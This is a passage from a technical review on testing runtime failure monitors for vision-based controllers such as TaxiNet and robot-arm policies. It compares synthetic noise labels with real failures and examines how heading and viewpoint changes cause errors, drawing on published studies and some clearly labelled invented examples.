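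A monitor trained only on clean frames reached 0.753 on the corrupted ones. It could not have learned the traces of any corruption, so much of its performance must come from signs of failure that also occur in ordinary video. Another, trained on severities 1 to 3, reached 0.831 on severities 4 and 5. These figures are not comparable with the 0.946 from the circularity control, which comes from a single pool. The 0.814, for instance, is the mean of six AUROCs, one for each corruption type.

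The training data may also include a type similar to the held-out one. When Pham and colleagues held out motion blur, their monitor still trained on Gaussian blur. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) shows that training on a similar type doesn't always help. Its monitor predicts from one image how the precision and recall of a person detector vary with the detector's confidence threshold under the current conditions. The paper measures the average gap between the predicted and true precision–recall curves, and compares it with the gap from always predicting the average curve of the training conditions.

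| Held-out type | Monitor | Always the average curve | Monitor trained on this type too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.085 | 0.229 | 0.062 |
| Fog | 0.098 | 0.181 | 0.054 |
| Glass blur | 0.161 | 0.099 | 0.051 |

The monitor did well on Gaussian noise after training on three other kinds of noise. It did worse than the constant guess on glass blur, even though it had also trained on three other kinds of blur. Glass blur harms the detector more than those three do, with an F1 of 0.52 at the detector's usual threshold, compared with 0.64 to 0.69. The monitor may have treated glass blur as one of the milder kinds.

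The tester can make the test harder by holding out a whole family of degradations, such as every kind of blur. Another way is to produce the same type of degradation with a second program, or in the simulated sensor instead of the finished image, to check whether the monitor relies on traces of the software.

A monitor could pass even the harder test without detecting errors on individual images. Becker and colleagues gave all images with the same type of degradation the same training target, so their monitor estimates how well the detector works under that type of degradation. Choosing one threshold per condition gave an average F1 of 0.6607, and choosing one per image gave 0.6604. Such a monitor can warn that the detector works badly in this kind of blur, but not that the detector has just missed a pedestrian.

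### Harmless degradations that should raise no alarm

The next check uses noisy roll-outs without a failure. For the taxiing aircraft, these are runs in which the position estimate stayed within tolerance and the aircraft stayed on the runway. The monitor's false-alarm rate on these runs should be close to its rate on clean, safe runs. A single rate for both would hide any difference. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives separate results for anomalous and ordinary driving conditions.

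Aher's health monitor was trained to reproduce its own severity formula. It would do badly on this check because it warned about five degradations that never made the detector fail.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, shows how to vary harm and unfamiliarity independently. The model classifies artificial points on a plane by which side of a line they lie on. Rotating the line makes some of the model's answers wrong. Sliding the points along the line makes them unfamiliar, but the answers remain right because each point stays on its own side. The study matched the two changes in size, so a monitor that measured only unfamiliarity could not distinguish them.

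The study's own monitor raised the alarm for larger slides but not for small ones. The paper also proves that no monitor that uses only the input's features can raise alarms for every harmful degradation and no harmless ones. A tester should therefore not expect zero alarms on harmless degradations, but can require a rate low enough for the machine to remain useful.

### Failures without any degradation

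Failures in clean runs provide the opposite check, because a monitor that responds only to noise will miss them. At the cutoff of 0.75, Pham and colleagues' 825 clean test frames contained 57 failures, and the monitor's AUROC was 0.793, compared with 0.483 for entropy. At 0.5, the frames contained 14 failures, and the AUROC was 0.877 for the monitor and 0.764 for entropy.

These results are much less certain than the number of frames suggests, because all the frames come from three operations and frames from the same operation resemble each other. Pham and colleagues therefore estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing three operations at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the AUROC for each of 5,000 draws. The 95% interval was 0.69 to 0.99 at the cutoff of 0.75. At the cutoff of 0.5, it was 0.48 to 0.99, a range that includes chance level, and one of the three operations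 had no failures.

The 24,750 corrupted frames show the same three operations, so the results on them are also less certain than results on 24,750 independent frames would be. Only more operations would narrow the intervals. For the taxiing aircraft, the equivalent would be more runways, weather conditions and starting states.

The tester can also combine this check with the previous one. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* divides roll-outs into four groups by whether they succeeded and whether the researchers had introduced unfamiliar conditions. It then compares successes in unfamiliar conditions with failures in familiar ones. A useful risk score is higher for the failures, whereas one that measures only unfamiliarity is higher for the successes.

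In the invented test at the start of this section, 20 clean runs failed and 100 noisy runs succeeded. The noise detector's AUROC is 0 on these two groups alone, but its pooled AUROC was 0.89 because these two groups account for only 2,000 of the 243,600 pairs, or 0.8%.

### A plain image-quality score as a baseline

If a simple measure of image quality predicts failure as well as the monitor does, the test gives no evidence that the monitor has learned anything more. *Edges Before Embeddings* (2026) describes the standard blur score, the variance of the Laplacian. For each pixel, the Laplacian is the sum of the brightness of its four neighbours minus four times its own. It is zero in a flat area and large at a sharp edge. At an edge where brightness jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, the Laplacian reaches a magnitude of 0.6. If blur spreads the same change evenly over three steps, the Laplacian reaches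 only 0.2, so a blurred image has a low variance.

The score is quick to compute but depends on the scene. A sharp image of plain asphalt has few edges, so it may score as blurred. Independent pixel noise with standard deviation σ adds about 20σ² to the variance, so a noisy image can score as sharper than a clean one. A fair baseline therefore needs several measures, such as brightness, contrast, sharpness and noise level. The tester should train a simple classifier on these measures, using the same runs and failure labels as the monitor, then compare the classifier with the monitor within each type and severity.

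Pham and colleagues compared their monitor with several confidence scores and with a score for sudden changes in the mask, but not with image quality alone. Feature importance measures how much each input contributes to the classifier's decisions. In the monitor they used on clean frames, brightness, contrast, sharpness and the share of bright reflections together made up 20.6% of the total importance, and confidence measures made up 57.9%. These shares don't show how well the four image-quality measures would perform alone. A classifier trained only on those four would show how much of the 0.81 to 0.86 within each severity they can explain.

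### Setting the threshold separately for each severity

Pham and colleagues also calibrated the alarm to miss no more than 10% of failures. A single threshold for all corrupted frames met this target overall but missed half the failures at the mildest severity. They then used Mondrian calibration, which divides the cases into groups and sets a threshold for each. For each group, they chose the highest threshold that missed no more than 10% of its failures in the calibration data.

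| Severity | Miss rate with one threshold | Miss rate with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 9.9% |
| All | 10.0% | 9.9% |

The overall miss rate can be low even when the monitor misses many of the failures at severity 1, because few failures occur there. If 200 of 10,000 failures were at that severity, missing half of them would add only one percentage point to it. But mild degradation may be the most common kind in operation, and a monitor that recognises severity is weakest there because the image still looks acceptable.

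The separate thresholds raised the overall false-alarm rate from 17.6% to 34.2%. At severity 1, it rose from 12.8% to 58.7%, so the monitor flagged more than half the correct frames. Pham and colleagues describe the result as a redistribution of safety and don't consider the alarms ready for clinical use.

The method also requires knowing how severely each frame is corrupted. In the test, the researchers knew this because they had injected the corruption. A real camera doesn't supply it, so a working system would have to estimate it from the image. An error in that estimate would lead to the wrong threshold, and the miss rates in the table don't account for such errors.

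### The same monitor with another model

A monitor may also depend on the perception network it was built for. Pham and colleagues applied their monitor, without retraining, to SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model. They gave SAM2 the correct box around each instrument but had not trained it on surgical images. SAM2 failed on 51.2% of frames at the 0.75 cutoff, compared with 6.9% of clean frames for the original network.

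| Monitor for SAM2 | AUROC, cutoff 0.5 | AUROC, cutoff 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred from the original network | 0.896 | 0.930 |
| Entropy | 0.984 | 0.988 |
| Trained on SAM2's own failures | 0.997 | 0.997 |

The transferred monitor still worked, but plain entropy did better. SAM2 was uncertain when it failed, whereas the original network was often confidently wrong. A monitor that beats a simple uncertainty score on one network may therefore not beat it on another.

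The researchers could not test the monitor on a second surgical data set because the labels were wrong. Every frame counted as a failure, so the AUROC was undefined. Their software was searching for the wrong instrument codes. In 58 of the 60 frames they inspected, the ground-truth mask was empty, so even a perfect prediction would have scored zero. Checking the failure rate and a few labelled frames before scoring a monitor can catch such mistakes.

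### What the landing monitors could detect

A degradation can test a monitor only if it changes that monitor's inputs. Dario and colleagues compared three monitors for the network that finds the runway during landing. The first is the monitor for unusual images described earlier. The second checks the aircraft's position and attitude (roll, pitch and yaw) against the permitted approach. For example, the aircraft must be within 3 nautical miles of the runway and its yaw within 10°. The third compares values inside the network with those seen during correct detections.

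Dario and colleagues applied five corruptions (changed brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and Gaussian noise) at three severities each. They left the recorded position and attitude unchanged, so the position monitor gives the same output for a clean image and all 15 corrupted copies. They tested only the other two monitors on the corrupted set. The position monitor can detect an unusual approach, but noise doesn't imitate one, so a noise test can't show how well this monitor works.

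The table shows how the other two monitors performed under Gaussian noise. Each cell gives the share of wrong answers flagged, then the share of correct answers flagged.

| Gaussian noise | Network errors | Unusual-image monitor | Internal-values monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Mild | 31.9% | 100% / 99.7% | 12% / 17% |
| Medium | 60.0% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 37% |
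| Strong | 81.6% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

As noted earlier, the unusual-image monitor detects noise rather than errors, so it would fail a circularity control.

On unmodified images, the internal-values monitor was the best of the three, catching about as many errors as the others with less than half the false alarms. Under noise, however, it flagged a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. This may be because it examines the values belonging to each detected runway. If noise makes the network miss the runway altogether, the monitor may have nothing to examine.

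On unmodified images, the position monitor caught 23% of the errors and flagged 20% of the correct answers. The three monitors often caught different errors, so using them together caught 48% of the errors, but it also flagged 39% of the correct answers.

### Failures that barely change the image

Some failures leave the image almost unchanged because their cause is physical. In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, Hwang, Seo and Won (2026) studied networks that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They replaced parts of the robot in simulation and checked whether a measure of visual shift predicted the loss of performance. They passed the first image from the modified robot and the matching image from the original robot through the network's own image encoder. The shift is one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of features, averaged over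 20 image pairs, so identical images give zero.

For the four networks that used a camera on the robot's wrist, larger shifts generally went with larger losses of success (rank correlations between −0.54 and −0.76). However, the measure did better than always answering "drop" for only one of these networks when used as a yes-or-no warning of a significant drop.

The researchers then separated a new gripper's appearance from its physics. In one version, the robot had the new gripper's shape and mechanics but the simulator drew the old gripper. The table compares this change with replacing the arm, for two of the networks, GR00T and τ₀. With the original robot, GR00T succeeded in 113 of 120 attempts and τ₀ in 116.

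| Change | GR00T: shift | GR00T: successes of 120 | τ₀: shift | τ₀: successes of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arm, original gripper | 0.004 | 99 | 0.020 | 98 |
| New gripper physics, old appearance | 0.002 | 27 | 0.029 | 15 |

The visual shifts are similar in size, but the new arm did little harm, while the new gripper physics caused most attempts to fail. For GR00T, the visual shift was smaller with the new physics than with the new arm. In a separate test of GR00T with the old appearance and the new physics, reducing the grip force from 140 to about 20 newtons cut successes from 29 to 14 in 100. Camera images can't show the force setting before the robot touches anything.

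Hwang and colleagues measured the shift before the robot moved, so a monitor that watches the whole run might still notice an object slipping. They propose a separate check for errors in movement, in which the robot makes six short test motions and software compares the commanded movement with the actual one. When they rotated the robot's base by 5° to 30°, the check recovered the angle to within about half a degree, although the first image showed no sign of the error.

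## Testing for failures caused by heading and viewpoint

The gripper changes that Hwang and colleagues tested barely altered the image. Turning the camera alters the image a lot but leaves it just as sharp and clean, so a monitor that has learned to recognise noise or blur has nothing to detect. In a vehicle that steers by camera, a turn can also grow, because a poor view leads to a wrong estimate and the resulting steering can point the camera even further from the view the network needs.

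### What noise changes and what a turn changes

Let x = (p, θ) be the aircraft's true position and heading, and R(x) the image that the simulator renders from that state in fixed light and weather. Let N_c add noise of severity c, where N₀ leaves the image as it is. If f is the perception network, its error is

e(x, c) = f(N_c(R(x))) − x

Noise changes c. A turn changes x, which alters both the image and the correct answer. The aircraft then moves to its next state:

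x′ = F(x, π(f(N_c(R(x)))))

Here π is the steering rule and F describes the aircraft's motion. When the noise stops, c returns to zero at once, but the aircraft stays where the noise has pushed it.

The injection label depends only on the severity c, so it is 0 for every image in a clean run, even where the error e(x, 0) is large enough to steer the aircraft off the runway. Adding more severity levels doesn't help, because these failures happen at severity zero.

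*Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes moving a robot arm's camera from moving its base. Some methods re-render training images from new camera positions to make the robot less sensitive to viewpoint. This changes only the image, whereas moving the base also changes which action is correct. A test that moves the camera but not the robot therefore reproduces only part of the effect of a turn.

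### How far the view moves

A camera with an image 640 pixels wide and a horizontal field of view of 60° has a focal length of 320 / tan 30° ≈ 554 pixels. If the camera turns by θ, a distant point that was in the centre of the image moves sideways by 554 tan θ pixels.

| Turn | Shift of a central point | Width of new scenery | Share of the image that is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 48 pixels | 62 pixels | 10% |
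| 10° | 98 pixels | 118 pixels | 18% |
| 20° | 202 pixels | 222 pixels | 35% |
| 30° | 320 pixels (at the edge) | 320 pixels | 50% |

A turn brings into view scenery that was outside the original frame, so no edit of the original image can supply it. Sliding the image sideways also gets the geometry wrong, because it moves every point by the same distance. In a 5° turn, a point in the centre moves 48 pixels, but a point at the edge moves 62 pixels towards the centre.

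The centreline can leave the image sooner than a distant point does. Suppose the camera is p metres to one side of the line and points outwards at an angle θ. A spot on the line d metres ahead is θ + arctan(p/d) from the centre of the image. It is visible only if this angle is below 30°, so the nearest visible part of the line is p / tan(30° − θ) metres ahead. At 5 m from the line, that distance is 9 m if the aircraft points along the runway and 28 m if it points 20° outwards.

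The problem can grow during a run, as in this invented example. The aircraft starts 5 m from the centreline, pointing 20° outwards, and the network mistakes a marking near the edge for the centreline. It outputs an offset of −3 m and a heading of 0° each time, so the controller steers −0.74 × (−3) = 2.2° further outwards.

| Time | Position | Heading | Nearest visible part of the centreline |
|---|---|---|---|
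| 0 s | 5.0 m | 20.0° | 28 m ahead |
| 1 s | 6.7 m | 22.2° | 49 m ahead |
| 2 s | 8.6 m | 24.4° | 88 m ahead |
| 3 s | 10.7 m | 26.7° | Aircraft is off the runway |

The severity is zero throughout. With correct estimates, the aircraft would have gone no further than about 7.3 m from the line.

### Where TaxiNet fails without added noise

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, looked for failures caused by heading and viewpoint in TaxiNet without adding noise. They computed a reachable tube, the set of starting states that lead off the runway, for headings up to 28° either way. They also computed the tube for an aircraft with perfect estimates, which separates perception failures from cases in which the aircraft cannot turn in time.

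The camera-based system had more unsafe states than the ideal one, particularly near the left and right edges of the runway. At 160 m along the runway, the network's errors were largest where the aircraft was near an edge and faced away from the centreline. The images from those states showed only a small part of the runway. A map of the errors closely resembled the tube, so the largest errors were mostly in states from which the aircraft failed.

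With perfect estimates the unsafe region was symmetric about the centreline, but with the camera it was larger on the right. Chakraborty and Bansal attribute this to the camera's position on the right wing, which gives it a wider view of the runway when the aircraft is left of the line. Suppose the example camera sits 5 m out on the right wing, and the aircraft is 8 m from the line and points 20° outwards. By the geometry above, the centreline comes into view about 72 m ahead if the aircraft is on the right, and about 19 m ahead if it is on the left. A test that covers only one side of the runway could therefore give a misleading failure rate for the other.

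The evidence that losing sight of the centreline causes the errors comes from comparing images with the error map. Nobody restored the missing part of the view to see whether the error went away. One way to check would be to retrain the network with the camera on the left wing. If the explanation is right, the lopsided pattern should flip.

Chakraborty and Bansal ran such an intervention on the side marking that led the aircraft off the runway in the morning but not at night. When they covered the marking in the morning images with a patch the colour of the runway, the aircraft taxied safely from the same starting state. They also pasted the bright morning marking into the night image and dimmed it step by step, and the error in the position estimate fell as the marking got darker. Since the rest of the image stayed the same, the marking must have caused the error.

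This failure occurs only from a small set of states, because the marking looks like a centreline only from certain aircraft positions and headings. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to find one example.

In their later work, Chakraborty and colleagues compared clear and overcast mornings and found almost the same unsafe states in both. They suggest this is because the system averages neighbouring pixels before the network processes the image, which reduces colour differences but keeps the lane markings. So changing the appearance of the whole image had little effect on safety, while changing the heading under the same sky could determine whether the aircraft stayed on the runway.

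### A safety score that followed the scene

A monitor can respond to a changed view and still fail to detect danger. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) examines a safety score based on CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches text. The score compares each camera image with eight captions about a racing car. Four describe safe driving, such as being centred on the track, and four describe danger, such as being about to hit a barrier. The score is high when the image matches the safe-driving captions better than the danger captions.

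They applied it to recorded runs of simulated racing cars whose controllers never received the score, so it could not affect the driving. The main analysis covered three controllers, 180 runs and 130 collisions, each collision preceded by at least 20 steps without contact. For every collision, they compared the score 5, 10 and 15 steps beforehand with the score at collision-free moments in the same run.

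The score began to fall about 20 steps before contact, which looks like a useful warning, but it then leveled off as the collision approached. The fall also appeared in a comparison limited to moments with similar distance and direction to the nearest hazard and similar time to contact.

If the score detected hazards, it should have fallen most when a hazard was close, but the point estimates showed the opposite pattern. The table gives the change in the score, measured in within-run standard deviations.

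| Situation before contact | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest hazard close | −0.34 | −1.07 to 0.33 |
| Nearest hazard far away | −1.37 | −1.79 to −0.96 |
| Hazard within 45° of straight ahead | −0.79 | −1.24 to −0.34 |
| No hazard within 45° of straight ahead | −1.80 | −2.40 to −1.20 |

Tetteh and Fleming did not test whether the differences between these rows are statistically significant, and the last row rests on only eight runs.

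The caption results support the same conclusion. Matches with captions about the car's place on the track fell before contact, even for "the racecar is off the track and unsafe", which should have matched better as danger grew. Matches with two captions that mention a collision but not the track showed no clear change. Replacing the four safe captions with their negations made almost no difference (−0.51 instead of −0.53), but replacing them with captions about unrelated scenes, such as a bowl of fruit, reversed the effect. The score seems to measure how closely the image resembles a racing car on a track.

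They then rendered the same states through four cameras. Across ten controllers, the score fell by 0.45 standard deviations in the view from the car, but by only 0.14 from a camera following the car and 0.08 and 0.05 in two overhead views. The last three changes were not statistically significant. The car's motion and the collisions were identical, so the choice of camera alone can remove the warning.

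No camera was best in every environment. In one of two further simulated environments, the score fell in three of the four views, and in the other it fell only in the overhead views. Tetteh and Fleming suspected that flat hazards on the floor were hard to see from the robot, so they made the hazards taller without changing the motion. This did not significantly shift the advantage towards the robot's own camera.

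The researchers suggest that the racing result occurs because the car becomes misaligned with the track, so the familiar scene leaves the picture before any hazard appears. The caption tests support the part about the scene, and the four cameras show that the view matters. But the researchers only inferred that the car's turning causes the change, since they matched moments by the position of hazards, not by the car's heading relative to the track, and moved the camera rather than turning the car. The effect was weak in the following camera, which would count against the explanation if that camera turned with the car.

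A direct test would place the car at one point on the track, turn it in steps of 5° and render an image at each step. If misalignment is the cause, the score should fall as the angle grows, even with every hazard removed.

The study also shows why better driving is poor evidence that a monitor works. In a separate driving simulation, controllers trained with the score had a catastrophe rate of 19.2%, compared with 28.1% without it. Replacing the score with a constant gave 17.6%, so the improvement did not depend on what was in the image.

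### Warnings that carry over poorly to another view

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested a monitor on OpenVLA, a network that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The monitor reads the network's internal activations and estimates whether a failure is near. They trained it on runs with a black rectangle covering part of the image, which cut successes from 57 to 17 out of 100.

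The monitor separated the 15 steps before a failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972 on failed runs with the rectangle and 0.689 on failed runs with camera jitter. It had therefore learned something beyond the rectangle, but much of its apparent skill did not carry over to camera jitter.

Part of the drop may come from how the 0.972 was measured. The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting states and random seed, so the monitor was tested on runs very similar to those it had learned from. The jitter runs also shared those starting states, but the arm could take different paths.

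The jitter slid the image sideways and filled the gap with black rather than truly changing the viewpoint, so the monitor might have recognised the black strip as another kind of covering. A rendered turn would have filled the gap with new scenery, and the monitor might do worse on that.

Networks that resist noise may not resist a change of view. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 robot controllers on simulated tasks in which something changed partway through. One controller, Fast-WAM, fell from 43.4% success to 0.3% when noise appeared in the image. Another, X-VLA, had a larger drop in success when the camera moved than under noise or any other change in the test. A tester who ranked the two by resistance to noise would therefore learn little about how they cope with a new view.

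Training also affects how well a controller handles a change of viewpoint. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), the success rate of π₀.₅, a widely used controller, fell by 16 percentage points when the cameras moved to positions absent from its training. The success rate of a controller designed for different camera positions fell by only 0.8 points.

It is also hard to predict which camera a monitor should use. Hwang and colleagues found that rotating the external camera did the most harm to X-VLA, but that features from the robot's wrist camera ranked the visual risk better.

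### When noise causes the turn

Noise and heading changes usually occur together in a roll-out. Noise leads to a wrong estimate, the controller turns the aircraft, and the aircraft may then leave the runway because of the camera's view after the turn. The run has both noise and a failure, so the injection label and the outcome label agree. A monitor that detects only noise gets credit for predicting the failure, although it would miss the same failure if a gust had turned the aircraft.

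Julian and colleagues found image disturbances that caused failures through such turns. When each pixel could change by at most 0.035, always pushing the steering one way did not make the aircraft leave the taxiway. The successful sequence turned it right, then sharply left and off the edge. With more disturbances to choose from, the search made the aircraft swing back and forth across the centreline until it left the taxiway.

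The view also mattered, because the network was easiest to fool where the aircraft crossed the centreline between two dashes. When the researchers replayed the same strategy from other points along the taxiway, only the runs that crossed in a gap reached the edge. The size of the disturbance was therefore not enough to predict the outcome.

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports both sudden and gradual failures under camera disturbances. For one disturbance, the vehicle's deviation from its path averaged 0.91 before failure and 0.75 in successful runs. For another, it averaged 0.80 before failure and 0.83 in successful runs, so these failures did not follow a build-up of deviation. A disturbance's effect on the network's separate predictions was only a limited guide to what happened when the network drove.

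### Re-rendering the noisy run without noise

With the saved clean copy of each degraded image and the run's clean twin, the tester can separate the effect of the noise on the current image from the effect of having reached a different state. Let x_t be the state at time t in the noisy run and y_t the state in the twin. Then

e(x_t, c) − e(y_t, 0) = [e(x_t, c) − e(x_t, 0)] + [e(x_t, 0) − e(y_t, 0)]

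The first bracketed term is the direct effect of noise on this view, and the second is the effect of the changed view. If the tester did not save the clean copies, the simulator can render them later from the logged states.

In the invented log shown earlier, noise was active from 6 to 14 seconds and the aircraft left the runway at 17 seconds. Suppose that at 13 seconds it was 4.5 m from the line and pointed 18° outwards. The position errors might look like this:

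| Time | Degraded image | Clean image, same state | Clean twin | Direct effect of noise | Effect of the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s | −3.0 m | −0.1 m | −0.1 m | −2.9 m | 0.0 m |
| 13 s | −5.0 m | −4.2 m | −0.1 m | −0.8 m | −4.1 m |

At 8 seconds the noise causes nearly all the error. By 13 seconds the network would be wrong by 4.2 m even on a clean image. The noise is still the original cause, since the noise-free twin stays on the runway, but removing it at this point may not keep the aircraft on the runway. The images from the last three seconds contain no noise, so the injection label for each is 0.

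The tester should also run the monitor on the clean images. If the risk score at 13 seconds is high on the degraded image but low on the clean one, the monitor is responding to the noise rather than the dangerous view. If the monitor uses earlier frames, the tester should re-render the whole sequence without noise, because a single clean image after several noisy ones would look like a sudden change.

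The tester can find out when the failure became unavoidable by restarting the simulation from several logged states with the noise switched off. If the aircraft recovers from its state at 9 seconds but not from its state at 13 seconds, the turn between those times made the failure unavoidable.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar design to study the effect of moving the camera. They compared runs with the camera in its original position, runs with the camera moved from the start, and runs in which the camera moved only after the robot had repeated its original actions and neared the object. Each controller attempted the same 1,000 cases in all three conditions.

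| Controller | Original camera | Moved from the start | Moved partway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π₀.₅ | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

X-VLA almost always failed when it had the new view from the start, so the view itself accounted for most of its drop in performance. Changing the view later did less harm to all three models, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the robot's path, because the robot had also made progress by then and spent less time with the new view.

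Individual cases give clearer evidence that the path matters. In 84 cases across the three controllers, the robot succeeded with the camera fixed in either position but failed when the camera moved partway through, so the new view alone was not too difficult. Some controllers plan several actions at once and may carry out outdated ones after the camera moves, but in 13 of the 84 cases the robot had none left.

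### Crossing heading with noise

Testers can use re-rendering to explain runs that have already happened. To measure how heading and noise combine, they can set both at the start and run every combination. The invented results below are for an aircraft that starts 5 m to one side of the centreline, with 100 runs in each cell. With perfect estimates, the aircraft would stay on the runway from all four headings.

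| Starting heading | Failures without noise | Failures with mild noise | Failures with strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° inwards | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0° | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 10° outwards | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| 20° outwards | 30 | 38 | 55 |

The full table shows 32 failures without noise, 30 of them from the same heading. A tester who used only the straight-ahead starts would see ten failures, all with noise, and might conclude that noise is the only danger. Noise and heading also reinforce each other, as strong noise adds eight failures per 100 runs at 0° and 25 at 20° outwards.

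A monitor that flags every noisy run catches 136 of the 168 failures, a recall of 81%, but it misses all 32 failures in clean runs. A circularity control keeps only degraded inputs and would remove those clean runs, so it cannot replace a test of recall on clean runs.

Every row should use the same random seeds for the noise. The starting points along the runway should also match, because markings and gaps in the centreline affect the result. If the camera is off-centre, the tester should also mirror each state to the other side of the runway. The renderer has to vary the heading while the controls are active, which rules out simulators with a fixed flight path, such as the one used by Zhu and colleagues.

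*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) provides heading and position levels that can be used to test TaxiNet. It divides headings between −35° and 35° into three equal ranges and positions within 8 m of the line into five. Running each of the 15 combinations 50 times at each of four noise levels takes about five hours (3,000 runs at six seconds each). But the middle range covers headings of nearly 12° either way, enough to shift a distant point by 114 pixels in the example camera. Narrower ranges would be better for finding the angle at which perception begins to fail.

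### Searching over starting headings

A fixed grid can miss failures that depend on an exact combination of position and heading, like the one with the side marking. Fremont and colleagues sampled more widely, with starting headings up to 30° either way, positions up to 8 m from the centreline and distances up to 2,000 m along the runway. They chose these limits so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline within ten seconds if its estimates were correct. Even at favourable times and places, some runs failed because the aircraft started at an extreme angle or far from the centreline.

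Without such limits, a search over headings can attribute failures to perception that no estimate could prevent. Under the TaxiNet equations, an aircraft that starts 7 m from the centreline and points 20° outwards gets at most 9.2 m from it if every estimate is correct. If it starts 8 m away with the same heading, it leaves the runway after two seconds, even with correct estimates. Repeating each failed run with the true state in place of the estimates identifies these cases, because they fail again.

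Testers can reasonably begin with random starts, then direct the search towards failures. Fremont and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts the sampling towards conditions that produced bad results. After about 1,200 runs on a retrained version of the network, the method drew 79% of its starting points from the stretch between 1,400 and 1,600 m, near a crossing with another runway that hid the markings. The same method can concentrate on dangerous headings.

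Like the searches described earlier, this one doesn't measure how often failures occur. Measuring that requires starting states drawn in proportion to how often the aircraft encounters them. A search also misses states that the aircraft reaches only through its own earlier errors, unless the tester adds states logged in previous roll-outs.

### Turns that should raise no alarm

Many turns are harmless, and some are necessary. An aircraft that starts 5 m from the line and points 20° away from it has to turn back, and with correct estimates it approaches the line at up to 10°. A 10° heading shifts a distant point by 98 pixels in the example camera. A monitor that reacts to any large change of view could therefore raise the alarm during the manoeuvre that brings the aircraft back to safety.

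In the invented table above, a monitor that flags every start at 20°, in either direction, catches 128 of the 168 failures but raises false alarms in 472 of the 1,032 safe runs (46%). If it flags only the outward headings, it catches 123 failures and the false-alarm rate falls to 17%. The test should therefore include matched pairs of states with the same position and the same size of heading error, one pointing inwards and one outwards.

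A fixed limit on heading cannot make this distinction. The position monitor that Dario and colleagues tested for landing aircraft accepts yaw of up to 10° either way. On unmodified images, it was hardly better than chance at detecting the network's errors.

The undisturbed runs by Julian and colleagues would make a good set of harmless turns. The aircraft started at headings up to 20° either way, and after 20 seconds its heading error was below 2° in all 400 runs. Under an outcome label, any alarm in those runs would be false. This result holds only for their network and for starts within 5 m of the line, so each new network needs its own set.

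How often failure follows a camera move depends heavily on the network. If a monitor raised the alarm in all 1,000 of Zhang and colleagues' cases in which the camera moved partway through, 88% of the alarms would precede a failure with X-VLA, but only 27% would with HiMem-WAM. Most of those HiMem-WAM failures also happened with the original camera. Moving the camera turned 66 of HiMem-WAM's successes into failures and 67 of its failures into successes.

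Lighting can also affect whether a view is dangerous. On some runways, the failure detector by Chakraborty and colleagues flagged a view by day but correctly accepted a similar one at night, when centreline lights helped TaxiNet estimate the aircraft's position. Testing each heading in several lighting conditions shows whether a monitor has learned such differences.

Testers need to count false alarms on clean runs as well as on noisy or turned ones. Mahato and Ren set their threshold so that 5% of steps in clean runs scored above it. Their monitor still gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per clean run. Some clean runs fail, so not every warning was false, but a robot that stopped at each one would rarely finish a task without interruption.

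## Comparing synthetic labels with real failures

A monitor can pass every simulated test of noise, harmless degradation and heading and still miss failures on a real runway, because the simulator may render glare inaccurately or leave out the cause of a real failure. Comparing synthetic results with real ones can reveal such faults, but the comparison must test the specific claim being made. If the same networks do well in synthetic and real fog, synthetic fog is useful for choosing between networks. A monitor's labels also require the same images to cause errors in both, which this comparison doesn't show.

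### Whether the same networks do well

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared networks that classify every pixel of a street scene, for example as road, car or pedestrian, all trained on the standard Cityscapes street images. They scored each network on Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic corruptions, at the third of five severities, and on ACDC, a set of real street images from night, fog, rain and snow. Across networks, the average synthetic score had a correlation of 0.759 with the real score. The researchers conclude that developers can compare the robustness of networks without collecting real images of bad conditions.

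The correlations for single conditions vary much more:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a matching name is little evidence of a matching effect.

*Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) offers weaker support from another task, matching points between images. The training method that did best on synthetic distortions also did best on naturally degraded images, but there it led the runner-up by only 0.2 points.

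Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 204 image classifiers in 213 conditions, including synthetic noise, blur and weather as well as unmodified photographs from new sources. Their measure is effective robustness:

ρ = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on standard images)

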